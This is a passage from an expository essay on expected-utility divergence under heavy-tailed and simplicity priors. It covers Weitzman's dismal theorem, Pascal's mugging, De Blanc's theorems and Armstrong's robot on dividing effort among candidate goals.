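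The infinity may come from extremely unlikely outcomes. Suppose $Y$ has 30 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1, and gamma is 2. As consumption falls from today's level, the contributions to $E[1/C]$ shrink until consumption is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that level, then grow. The chance of an outcome that bad is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴, and the tail doesn't contribute as much as the rest of the integral until consumption is about 10⁻⁷⁷ of today's. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, the contributions start growing at 2% of today's consumption, and the chance of consumption falling that low is about 0.2%. The expectation is infinite in both cases, but only the second seems worrying.

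Ñíguez and colleagues propose replacing the Student distribution with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which can give large deviations more weight than the normal density alone. Expected utility is then finite for every gamma, but only because the normal factor still dominates for large enough deviations, so the distribution isn't heavy-tailed.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used this mechanism to make a five-step argument about climate policy.

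1. Today's consumption is 1, and future consumption after climate damage is $C = e^Y$. With power utility, one extra sure unit of future consumption is worth $E[C^{-\gamma}]$ units today, apart from time discounting.
2. $Y$ equals $\mu + sZ$, where $Z$ has a known shape and the scale $s$ is unknown. Weitzman compares $s$ to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.
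3. The agent starts with a prior proportional to $s^{-k}$ and learns from $n$ observations. Its density for $Y$ then falls only as $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, even if $Z$ itself is bounded.
4. Marginal utility grows exponentially as $Y$ falls, so $E[C^{-\gamma}]$ is infinite, however large $n$ is.
5. To get a finite number, Weitzman puts a floor $D$ under consumption. The floor depends on $\lambda$, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death (or, here, of the end of civilization):

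$$D = \left[1 + (\gamma - 1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\gamma-1)}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 2, a $\lambda$ of 100 gives a floor of about 0.01, and 1,000 gives about 0.001. Under the dismal theorem, the value of the extra sure unit goes to infinity as $\lambda$ does, for any fixed $n$ and $k$.

This result concerns the first small unit and doesn't imply that society should give up everything. Suppose future consumption is 1, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is 0, and gamma is 2. The first unit of sure future consumption has infinite value, but an agent that can move consumption into the future one for one will move only about 0.6% of today's consumption. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits this objection to Horowitz and Lange and to Karp, and proves that under mild conditions it is never optimal to transfer everything.

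Millner also argues that the objection isn't decisive, because no climate policy delivers future consumption with certainty. Suppose the chance of warming above $T$ falls as $1/T$, and consumption falls as $1/T^2$ at high temperatures. The chance of consumption below $c$ is then proportional to $c^{1/2}$, so expected utility is finite only if gamma is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of 6.7 for the damage exponent, gamma has to be below about 1.15. If no policy makes the tail thinner, expected utility stays infinite whatever society does.

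Critics also questioned the prior. Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that climate sensitivity has an upper limit of around 12°C. Millner replied that consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature, and any positive chance of zero consumption gives an expected utility of minus infinity when $\gamma$ is 1 or more. Millner accepted that a different prior for $s$, such as an exponential, would give tails that fall faster than any power. But the expectation is still infinite if $Z$ is normal, because $E[C^{-\gamma}]$ for a given $s$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma^2 s^2/2}$, which grows faster than any exponential prior falls. For a finite expectation, the agent's credence in large values of $s$ would have to fall about as fast as a normal distribution's tail, or faster.

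Weitzman anticipated the reply that one can cut off the tail or bound the utility function. Doing so gives a finite number, but as with a cap on stakes, that number depends heavily on where the cut is. For example, with the earlier lower tail of index 1.1 and a gamma of 2, raising $\lambda$ from 100 to 1,000 raises the value of a sure unit from about 140 to about 1,110, and nobody knows $\lambda$ to within a factor of ten. Responding to critics, Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these simple ideas than to the particular mathematics.

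The most thorough recent test is Anthoff and Tol's *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021). They restated the theorem as a claim that the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, has a tail index below 1. They then ran each of three climate-economy models 100,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. With a time preference of 1% a year and a gamma of 1, one of their estimators gave an index of about 9 for the DICE model and 0.6 for FUND, where the FUND figure gives more weight to losses in poor regions. Raising time preference to 3% raised FUND's index to about 3.5. The third model, PAGE, had a thin tail, partly because it draws its parameters from distributions with upper and lower limits. In the final version (2022), they concluded that two of the models don't support the theorem and that FUND does at low discount rates, by most estimators. Previously published estimates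 of the social cost of carbon gave the theorem qualified support.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, and a collision would reduce consumption to zero. With gamma above 1, the utility function implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

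Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, reached a similar position from the axioms of expected utility. If a lottery has infinite expected utility, mixing a tiny chance of it into a poor option makes that option better than any ordinary one, which violates the axioms. The same argument applies in reverse to a lottery worth minus infinity. Arrow and Priebsch therefore looked for utility functions that are bounded above and below. No constant gamma gives both bounds, because utility is unbounded above when gamma is 1 or less and unbounded below when gamma is 1 or more. Relative risk aversion has to increase with consumption, from a low value when consumption is near zero to above 1 when consumption is high.

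Ikefuji and colleagues worked out exactly what is needed for the value of a sure future unit to be finite under every distribution. They assumed that relative risk aversion never falls as consumption rises and that absolute risk aversion, $-U''/U'$, never rises. The condition is then

$$\int_0^{\epsilon} \frac{-U''(x)}{U'(x)}\,dx < \infty \quad \text{for some } \epsilon > 0.$$

The integrand is the rate at which the logarithm of marginal utility falls, so the condition amounts to finite marginal utility at zero. Power utility fails for every positive gamma, because its integrand is $\gamma/x$. Their preferred alternative, which they call Pareto utility, passes:

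$$U(x) = 1 - \left(\frac{\ell}{x+\ell}\right)^{k}.$$

The relative risk aversion of Pareto utility rises from 0 at zero consumption toward $k+1$. In one climate-economy model, replacing normal shocks with Student-t shocks leaves power utility without a finite answer. With Pareto utility, the same replacement changes optimal current consumption by less than 0.2%, even at the highest level of uncertainty tested.

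This stability depends on a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be. Their $\ell$ is about a quarter of current consumption per person and their $k$ is 1.5, which makes losing all consumption only about nine times as bad as losing half of it. A smaller $\ell$ would make total loss much worse. Millner studied a similar function, which adds a constant to consumption and raises the sum to a power. Under a very heavy-tailed distribution, reducing the constant from 1 to 0.001 raised the value of a sure unit by a factor of about 10⁸.

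Even a very low floor limits how much improbable events can affect a choice. If utility has a total range of $R$, changing what happens in an event of probability $\varepsilon$ moves each option's expected utility by at most $\varepsilon R$, so it cannot change the ranking of two options whose expected utilities differ by more than $2\varepsilon R$. Millner thinks a theorem of this kind, due to Chichilnisky, settles the matter for policy choice, however low the floor is. But lowering the floor by a factor of a billion makes the agent sensitive to events about a billion times less likely.

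People don't agree on how low the floor should be. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses an experiment in which Chanel and Chichilnisky offered subjects $220,000 to swallow one pill from a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half accepted, so for them death can't be infinitely bad. If we assume each extra dollar is worth the same, the other half valued their own lives at $220 trillion or more.

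### Goals that treat something as unboundedly bad

The value that a goal hypothesis assigns to an outcome has no lower bound, unlike consumption, which can't fall below zero. Under some hypotheses, an act might be a terrible wrong, or a loss might be worse than any finite number of ordinary losses. Outer curvature, the agent's risk aversion across hypotheses, gives such hypotheses more influence than plain averaging would.

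Suppose an agent applies $g(v) = 1 - e^{-v/100}$ to value on the shared scale. This function has a ceiling of 1, and it makes the agent only moderately cautious about everyday gambles. For example, the agent values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 38. Now suppose the agent is considering an act that is worth 10 under nearly all of its credence, but −2,000 under one hypothesis with a credence of one in a million. Under linear averaging, that hypothesis subtracts 0.002 from a gain of 10, and the agent goes ahead. After applying $g$, the gain is 0.095 and the expected loss is about 485, so the agent refuses. It would go ahead only if its credence in the hypothesis were below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

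This curve also gives an expected utility of minus infinity for every heavy-tailed distribution of losses, because its disutility grows exponentially with the loss. A power law with an index of 2 has a finite average loss, so a linear agent's expected utility is finite, while the risk-averse agent's is minus infinity.

Less extreme concave curves don't solve the problem. An increasing concave function lies below its tangent line, so as losses grow it falls at least as fast as a straight line. If the average loss is infinite, expected utility is therefore minus infinity under every such function, provided the gains don't also contribute an infinity. When the function has a ceiling but no floor, amplifying a hypothesis adds almost nothing to the appeal of its recommendations once that appeal is near the ceiling, but it keeps adding to the force of its prohibitions. If acting has an infinite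 expected loss under one hypothesis and not acting has one under another, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent can't rank them.

Giving each hypothesis its own floor isn't enough either. Millner shows this with a population of people whose utilities are all bounded. Each person's utility is $-(0.1 + c)^{-\varphi}$, where $c$ is consumption and $\varphi$ measures risk aversion, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1 across people. Each person's floor is $-10^{\varphi}$, but average utility is minus infinity whenever consumption is below about 0.27. If we read the people as goal hypotheses and their shares of the population as credences, the floors have a heavy tail with an index of about 0.43, so inner curvature fails to limit the stakes on the side of losses too.

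The agent needs a single lower bound on the shared scale that applies to every hypothesis. Suppose it counts a loss of $x$ as $-100x/(100+x)$, which never goes below −100. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a million can then subtract at most 0.0001 from an option's expected utility, even if the option is infinitely bad under that hypothesis.

But when losses are unlimited, no increasing concave function can have a floor. A utility function with a floor must therefore be convex somewhere, and the agent seeks risk where it is convex. The agent in this example values a sure loss of 1,000 at −90.9 and a 90% chance of losing a million at −90.0, so it would choose the gamble even though the average loss is 900 times as large. Pareto utility avoids this because consumption can't fall below zero, so the curve can be concave everywhere and still have a floor. An agent uncertain about its goal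 could use such a curve only if it knew the worst value that any of its hypotheses could assign.

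## What if the prior weights goals by their simplicity?

The earlier examples used hand-picked priors, such as a Pareto or a lognormal. A less arbitrary approach is to give simpler hypotheses more credence, which algorithmic information theory makes precise. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives $x$ a weight of about $2^{-K(x)}$, so a hypothesis that needs 20 extra bits is about a million times less likely. The weights add up to at most 1 because the programming languages used for this purpose don't allow one complete program to be the beginning of another.

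A goal's weight depends on the language used to describe it, but only up to a constant factor. By the invariance theorem (*Information vs Dimension*, 2024), switching from one universal language to another changes every goal's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Changing the weights by a constant factor can't make an infinite sum finite, so the results below hold in every universal language.

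### Pascal's mugging

A simplicity prior penalizes long descriptions, but a short description can name an enormous number. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with Knuth's arrow notation. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. Each further arrow adds very little to the length of the description.

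Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The story about magic powers is more complex than it sounds in English, so its prior probability is tiny, but not nearly small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky suggests a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives about 3↑↑↑↑3 expected deaths.

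One could reply that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if the victim pays, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with numbers this large, the slightest difference between the two probabilities would determine the choice.

Yudkowsky (2013) later explained in *Pascal's Muggle* that the argument needs numbers that grow at least as fast as a double exponential. If the mugger offers to save a googol lives ($10^{100}$), a complexity of 332 bits is enough to offset the stakes, and a full description of the mugger's universe might well be that long. To offset a googolplex lives ($10^{10^{100}}$), the description would need more than a googol bits. Nick Bostrom's later version of the mugging, which offers $10^{18}$ happy days, doesn't raise this problem, because one can reasonably give the mugger less than one chance in $10^{18}$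 of telling the truth.

An agent with a simplicity prior has the problem even without a mugger, because it already gives some weight to every such hypothesis, and the terms in its expected utility can keep growing as the hypotheses get more complex.

### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this happens under quite general conditions. The agent in the theorem sends an input to an unknown environment, which returns a number. The theorem makes three assumptions:

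- The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far.
- Some computable function gives a positive lower bound on those probabilities. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable. A simplicity prior qualifies, because the $n$th program on a list has a weight of at least a constant times $1/n^2$.
- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below some unbounded computable function. If the utility function is itself computable, it only needs to be unbounded.

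Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input that the agent hasn't yet tried fails to converge.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver function, which measures how much a program of a given size can produce before it halts. For a fixed untried input, let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs returns. No computable function is always larger than $B$. If some computable function $F$ were, one could write a program that looks up its own position $n$ on the list and returns $F(n)$. Then $B(n)$ would be at least $F(n)$, which is a contradiction. A small adjustment to $F$ shows that $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

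De Blanc then converts the program that achieves $B(n)$ into an environment that repeats all the observations so far and responds to the new input with an outcome whose utility is at least $B(n)$ in absolute value. The conversion and the lower bound on probabilities are both computable, so some computable function $q(n)$ is at least one over the environment's probability. Since $B(n)$ exceeds $q(n)$ infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the expected utility have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum can't converge.

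More observations don't help, because the constructed environments fit all of them. But the expectation of a bounded utility function always converges. So for computable utility functions, expected utility converges if and only if utility is bounded.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a general reinforcement learner. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc thought the dependence on perceptions was perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, and compared it to caring about one's perception of family and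 friends rather than about the people themselves.

### Amplified goals

De Blanc's agent knows its utility function but is uncertain about its environment. An agent that is uncertain about its goal can face the same problem even if it knows its environment perfectly, because a short description can also specify a goal with enormous stakes.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can reasonably be unsure whether a moral theory or an amplification of it is correct. Their main example is Sophie, who gives extra weight to her family and friends, then comes to think that everyone counts equally. She might decide that her relationships never added any value, which lowers her family to the level of strangers. Or she might decide that she has a morally important relationship with everybody, which raises strangers to the level of her family and makes this second view an amplification of the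 first.

They also argue that multiplying all of a theory's values by any real number $k$ produces a distinct theory. "Utilitarianism" then refers to an infinite family of theories, and an agent has to divide its credence among them.

To set these weights, MacAskill and colleagues rely partly on intuition. For example, they consider prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. They judge that a version that values a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country about as much as utilitarianism does should get much more credence than one that values it a million times as much. This seems right, but "much more" could mean a thousand times or a trillion times, and with linear utility the difference matters a lot.

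Baker explains why evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. People choose between moral theories mostly by how plausible their verdicts and explanations are, and Baker defines amplifications so that they share the original theory's verdicts and explanations. A theory and its amplifications are also about equally simple, general and coherent with background knowledge, whereas an outlandish factual claim, such as the mugger's, usually does much worse than its rivals on these criteria. Only raw intuition is left to decide between a theory and its amplifications, and Baker thinks it can't rule out every extreme amplification.

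Sophie's two views offer different explanations, so arguments could favour one over the other. But her case supports only a modest amplification, and it's hard to think of a similar story that would distinguish $k = 10^{50}$ from $k = 10^{51}$. If the evidence is equally likely under two values of $k$, then by Bayes' theorem their relative credence stays the same as in the prior.

A simplicity prior depends on an arbitrary choice of language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) notes a standard response, which is that the different priors converge as data accumulate. This defence is weaker if no data bear on $k$, because the credences about $k$ that an agent would have under different priors then never converge.

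### Why even very slow functions diverge

De Blanc's theorems are about environments and don't cover amplifications. The following proof is new here, although the idea behind it is similar.

Let $k$ be a positive whole number with weight $2^{-K(k)}$, and let $f$ be any positive, unbounded, computable function. For instance, $f(k)$ could be the utility, after outer curvature, of an option that is worth $k$ on the shared scale. For each $j$, let $k_j$ be the first number for which $f(k_j) \ge 2^j$. A program can find $k_j$ by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it only has to contain $j$ and a fixed search routine. Writing down $j$ takes about $2\log_2 j$ bits. For some constant $c$, then, $K(k_j) \le 2\log_2 j + c$, and

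$$f(k_j)\, 2^{-K(k_j)} \;\ge\; \frac{2^j}{2^{c} j^2}.$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as $j$ increases, so the expectation contains arbitrarily large terms. Since all the terms are positive, their sum is infinite.

With the base-2 logarithm and $c = 50$, for example, the term for $j = 10$ is only about $10^{-14}$. The terms pass 1 at $j = 62$ and reach about $10^{11}$ at $j = 100$, where the amplification is $2^{2^{100}}$. A short program can compute that number even though it is enormous.

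More curvature doesn't help. To reach a utility of 1,024, $k$ must be about a million under the square root, $2^{1024}$ under the base-2 logarithm, and $2^{2^{1024}}$ under the logarithm of the logarithm. In each case the program needs only the number 10 and a slightly different search routine.

The result is closely related to Menger's construction, in which the prizes grow fast enough to make expected utility infinite for any given unbounded utility function. If the utility function is computable, so is Menger's gamble. According to *Information vs Dimension*, $2^{-K}$ is at least a constant times every computable probability distribution on the whole numbers. A simplicity prior therefore contains a fixed fraction of Menger's gamble for every computable unbounded utility function at once. In the terms used for power-law priors, the simplicity prior has a tail index of 0.

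An agent can sometimes compare two options even when both have infinite expected utility. If one option is worth $2k$ and another $k$ under every amplification, logarithmic utility puts the first ahead by $\ln 2$ whatever $k$ is, so the agent could rank them by their average difference. With square-root utility, that average is infinite. Logarithmic utility has the same problem if an option can achieve nothing. If an outcome worth $v$ has utility $\ln(1+v)$, which avoids the logarithm of zero, the gap between $k$ and nothing is $\ln(1+k)$, and its average is infinite.

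### Bounded utility

A bound on the shared scale makes the expectation finite, but enormous amplifications still have a surprising influence. They now count only in proportion to the agent's credence in them, but under a simplicity prior the total credence in amplifications above $x$ falls more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. The agent will barely distinguish between $k = 10^{50}$ and $k = 10^{500}$ when both are near the ceiling, yet it may still give both a noticeable weight.

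An agent's utility function can also be bounded without anyone setting a limit on it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and proved that an optimal policy exists. Their agents have a finite set of possible actions and perceptions, so every continuous function of infinite histories is bounded. Continuity therefore excludes an agent whose utility is the number of steps before a red light first comes on, or zero if the light never does. Every history gives this agent a finite utility, but its utility has no upper limit across histories.

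### Uncomputable utility

The theorems don't settle whether an uncomputable, unbounded utility function could have a finite expectation. De Blanc suggested that utility could equal the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, and stated that its expectation would be finite. That is true for de Blanc's example prior, which gives the $i$th program a weight of $2^{-i}$. This weight shrinks much faster than $2^{-K}$, because describing $i$ takes only about $2\log_2 i$ bits.

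The suggestion fails with weights of $2^{-K}$. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the sum of $K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}$ over all finite strings $s$ is infinite. If it were finite, one could rescale its terms into a new prior that a program can approximate from below. The weights $2^{-K}$ must be at least a constant times every such prior, but the ratio of this new prior to $2^{-K(s)}$ would be proportional to $K(s)$, which is unbounded. The same proof shows that the sum is still infinite when the logarithm of $K(s)$ replaces the factor $K(s)$.

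Some unbounded functions do have a finite expectation. Let $g(k)$ be the largest whole number $j$ for which the numbers from $k$ upward have a combined weight below $4^{-j}$ (or 0 if there is none). The chance that $g$ reaches $j$ is less than $4^{-j}$, so its expectation is below 1/3. But $g$ reaches 100 only when $k$ is larger than every number that a program of 200 bits or fewer can output. No agent could calculate such a utility, and in practice it would be hard to distinguish from a bounded one.

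### A smaller set of hypotheses

De Blanc also mentions considering fewer environments. For goals, this could mean setting a maximum value of $k$, but the answer would then depend on that maximum, as it does with any cap on heavy-tailed stakes. Baker also objects to the proposal that agents may ignore any theory they know to be false. Suppose an agent dismisses the amplification by exactly $k$ as too extreme. It could easily have judged the amplification by $k - 0.0000001$ the same way, even though that one is acceptable by its own standard. On a common view of knowledge, a judgement with so little margin for error doesn't count as knowing.

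A gentler restriction changes how the agent describes numbers. The agent can't use $2^{-K}$ exactly anyway, because the simplicity prior isn't computable, as Neth points out. Suppose the agent must write $k$ in binary and can't abbreviate it with a program. With a standard code, this takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits, and the chance that $k$ is at least $2^m$ is $2^{-m}$. The St Petersburg game has the same tail, so square-root utility is again enough for a finite expectation.

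So the strongest form of the result depends on letting programs specify numbers. But it's hard to see why an agent should be certain that the scale of its goal has no short description. If it gives even a thousandth of its credence to the program-based prior, the infinity returns.

Yudkowsky also considered penalizing hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. This would deal with the mugger but would also favour some strange beliefs about physics, such as that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a universe like that needs much less memory than one with real galaxies.

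### Penalizing stakes directly

The remaining option is to make credence fall as stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do this, which *Pascal's Muggle* develops as the "leverage penalty". If $N$ people exist, very few of them can each be responsible for the fate of all the others, so before looking at any evidence, a person should put the chance of being in that position at roughly $1/N$. A $1/N$ chance of saving $N$ people is worth about one life, so the mugger can't make the offer more valuable by naming a larger $N$.

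The penalty isn't enough by itself. There are infinitely many possible values of $N$, and if each contributes about one life, the sum is still infinite. Combining it with a simplicity prior solves this:

$$\sum_N \frac{2^{-K(N)}}{N} \times N = \sum_N 2^{-K(N)} \le 1.$$

The main objection is that such a penalty can outweigh even overwhelming evidence. Suppose that the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and, when refused, tears open the sky to reveal the machine that would do it. To believe the offer, the victim would need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if the offer is genuine than if it isn't. Yudkowsky estimates that a lifetime of sensory data could provide a ratio of at most $10^{10^{26}}$, which is far less than a googolplex. A more worrying example is a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations imply that our descendants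 could number a googolplex, her colleagues would have to reject them under the penalty.

Stakes on the scale of the visible universe don't cause this problem. *Pascal’s Muggle* estimates the potential future at around $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and the chance of being one of the hundred billion humans who could determine it at about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming odds that low takes 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes supply around a million bits a second.

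A partial reply for the extreme cases is that the victim can pay while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The victim's credence then rises from $1/N$ to $10^9/N$, and the expected benefit of paying rises to a billion lives. Yudkowsky found this behavior a bit suspicious, and would rather have an agent treat such evidence as a sign that its prior was wrong. He called the whole proposal weak and the problem wide open.

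Hanson's rationale doesn't apply to amplified goals. It relies on the fact that few people can be in a position to affect many others. If one life matters $k$ times as much as we thought, everyone who can save a life faces higher stakes, and nobody has to be in a rare position. An agent can still make the expectation of $k$ finite by dividing its credence in each amplification by $k$, but it needs some other reason to do so. MacAskill and colleagues argue that high stakes aren't such a reason in the empirical case. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value until physicists had done the calculations, but that was no reason to take it less seriously.

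A penalty on stakes also doesn't prevent swamping. In the welfare example, insects outnumber people a billion to one. If the penalty gives the agent a starting credence of one in a billion that insects count, the projects for people and for insects have the same expected value. A single piece of evidence that favours insects by ten to one then makes the insect project's expected value ten times higher, so the agent spends everything on insects even though it is still 99.999999% sure that they don't count.

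## How does an agent divide its effort among candidate goals?

So far the agent has mostly faced all-or-nothing choices, such as which project to fund, but an agent can usually divide its money, time or computing power. Suppose it has one unit of resources and gives a share $b_i$ to goal hypothesis $i$, and that effort spent on one goal achieves nothing if a different goal is the correct one.

With linear value, the agent maximizes $\sum_i p_i s_i b_i$. Moving effort to the goal with the largest $p_i s_i$ always raises this sum, so the agent puts all its effort into that goal, even if its $p_i s_i$ is larger by only a fraction of a percent.

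With curved utility, the agent shifts effort until the last bit adds the same amount everywhere. Take a curve from the gamma family. Under inner curvature, goal $i$ contributes $p_i s_i u_\gamma(b_i)$, and a little more effort on it adds $p_i s_i b_i^{-\gamma}$. Setting these amounts equal across goals gives

$$b_i \propto (p_i s_i)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Under outer curvature, goal $i$ contributes $p_i u_\gamma(s_i b_i)$, a little more effort adds $p_i s_i (s_i b_i)^{-\gamma}$, and

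$$b_i \propto p_i^{1/\gamma} \, s_i^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}.$$

In an example with two goals, the probable one has a credence of 0.99 and stakes of 1, and the improbable one has a credence of 0.01 and stakes of 10,000. The table gives the improbable goal's share of the effort.

| Gamma | Inner curvature | Outer curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 50.5% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 99% | 1% |
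| 2 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 72% | 0.025% |
| Very large | 50% | 0.01% |

Under inner curvature, more curvature only moves the shares closer to equality, so the improbable goal never gets less than half the effort. Under outer curvature, when gamma is 1, the stakes have no effect and each goal's share equals its credence. This is because multiplying a goal's stakes by a constant adds a constant to the logarithm, which doesn't change the value of additional effort.

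When the outer gamma is above 1, higher stakes reduce a goal's share of effort, because a little effort already produces a lot of value on the shared scale. For example, if an agent with an outer gamma of 2 comes to believe that the improbable goal matters ten times more than it thought, it will cut that goal's share from 0.1% to 0.03%.

Suppose the agent draws a large number of equally credible hypotheses from the earlier heavy-tailed Pareto prior with index 1.1, and each hypothesis needs its own project. This prior puts 0.05% of the credence on stakes above 1,000. Under the same formulas, linear value sends all the effort to the hypothesis with the highest stakes. With inner curvature, the hypotheses above 1,000 together get 50% of the effort when gamma is 1 and 1.6% when it is 2. With outer curvature, they get 0.05% when gamma is 1 and 0.0016% when it is 2.

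So inner curvature can protect the other goals when the agent divides its effort, although it did not change the tail's share of expected value when one option served every goal at once. How much curvature is needed depends on the prior. If the inner gamma is below $1/\alpha$, which is 0.91 here, the agent gives one hypothesis a large part of its effort no matter how many hypotheses it draws.

### Armstrong's robot

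In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. Under one candidate goal, it earns 1 for each turn on the left square. Under the other, it earns 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot gives 50.1% credence to the left goal and 49.9% to the right goal, and it has no way to learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

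Armstrong argues that committing to the favored goal isn't a mistake, even though it looks like a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Suppose someone cares only about the right-hand square and doesn't yet know which goal the robot will favor. If both goals are equally likely to be the favorite, a robot that commits to the favorite earns this person an average of 0.5 a turn. A robot that keeps walking between the squares earns less because it spends turns in the middle, and it earns only 0.25 if it never stops for more than one turn. So this person should accept the rule in advance, though they'd regret it if the credences turned out to favor the other goal.

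The argument needs several conditions, and Armstrong thinks we fear concentration because real cases usually violate them.

One condition is that the correct goal has a fair chance of being the favorite. Armstrong expects the goals people actually want to be complicated. A prior that penalizes complexity, such as a simplicity prior, puts those goals at a disadvantage, and they have no chance if the designers left them out of the set of candidates. Armstrong considers this the hardest problem. The bargain also fails when the stakes are unequal. If the right goal had 10,000 times the stakes of the left goal, the agent would never favor the left goal unless its credence in that goal was above 99.99%.

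The two goals must also be equally easy to pursue. Flourishing lives are hard to produce, but a variable meant to record flourishing may be easy to increase. An agent that considers many goals will tend to put its effort into those that are easy and not too improbable. To correct for this, Armstrong proposes rescaling the goals before averaging them.

With inner curvature, however, ease matters less than Armstrong's account suggests. If a unit of effort on goal $i$ achieves $e_i$ units, the shares become

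$$b_i \propto (p_i s_i)^{1/\gamma} \, e_i^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}.$$

Ease enters this formula the same way stakes enter the formula for outer curvature. Greater ease increases a goal's share of effort only when gamma is below 1, and reduces it when gamma is above 1. If the 10,000 in the worked case measures how much an agent can achieve, with equal stakes, inner curvature also gives the improbable goal 1% of the effort when gamma is 1 and 0.1% when gamma is 2.

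### Slightly diminishing returns

The last condition is linearity. Armstrong changed the robot's goals so that, after $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there earns $1/(\ln n + 1)$. This inner curvature is very mild. After a million turns, the reward is still 0.07, and doubling that number reduces it by only about 5%. Armstrong also made the robot discount future rewards, since otherwise it has no best policy. The robot now visits both squares infinitely often, for any discount rate and any credences above zero. If it stayed on the left forever, the reward there would eventually fall so far that the robot would do better by going to the right.

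This makes a big practical difference when the credences are 50.1% and 49.9%. If we ignore travel, the robot divides its first million turns about 51 to 49. But "infinitely often" is a weak guarantee when the credences are very unequal. With a credence of 99% in the left goal, the robot would first go right only after more than 10⁴² turns.

The agent may also be unsure how fast returns diminish. An anonymous commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that goals with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average, and a simple example confirms this. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.99 to a goal with logarithmic value and 0.01 to a goal with linear value, and that their stakes are equal. It gives the logarithmic goal 99 units of resources and the linear goal everything beyond that. If it has a million units, the linear goal gets 99.99% of them. Diminishing returns therefore restrain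 an agent only if nearly all of its goal hypotheses have them, or if it also limits how much the exceptions count. Armstrong proposed rescaling here as well.

Dividing effort among candidate goals wastes some of it, since most of the candidates are wrong. In an earlier post, *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) proposed giving an AI its designers' best guess at the goal together with their uncertainty about that guess. Wei Dai objected in the comments that such an AI could waste astronomical resources on values that people might have but don't. Armstrong replied that the loss can be acceptable if the alternative is to maximize the wrong thing, especially if human values have diminishing returns. The size of the loss depends on the curvature of the utility function. If value is linear in resources, halving a goal's resources halves its value.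 If value is the logarithm of resources and the goal starts with 10⁵⁰ units, halving them reduces its value by only 0.6%.

### Gains from trade between goals

The examples so far assume that effort on one goal achieves nothing under the others. Armstrong also considered a robot with two extra squares. One earns 0.7 a turn under the left goal and 0.5 under the right, and the other earns the reverse. The robot's expected reward is 0.60 on the first extra square and 0.50 on the plain left square, so it goes to the extra square and stays there. It then earns half of the maximum under the right goal instead of nothing. This compromise doesn't require a curved utility function, and it remains the best choice until the robot's credence in the left goal passes 62.5%.

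A large difference in stakes leaves much less room for compromise. In the worked case, a linear agent gets 100 in expectation by working only on the improbable goal. A joint project that served the probable goal perfectly would gain 0.99 from it, so to match that 100, the project would have to serve the improbable goal at least 99% as well as a dedicated project does.

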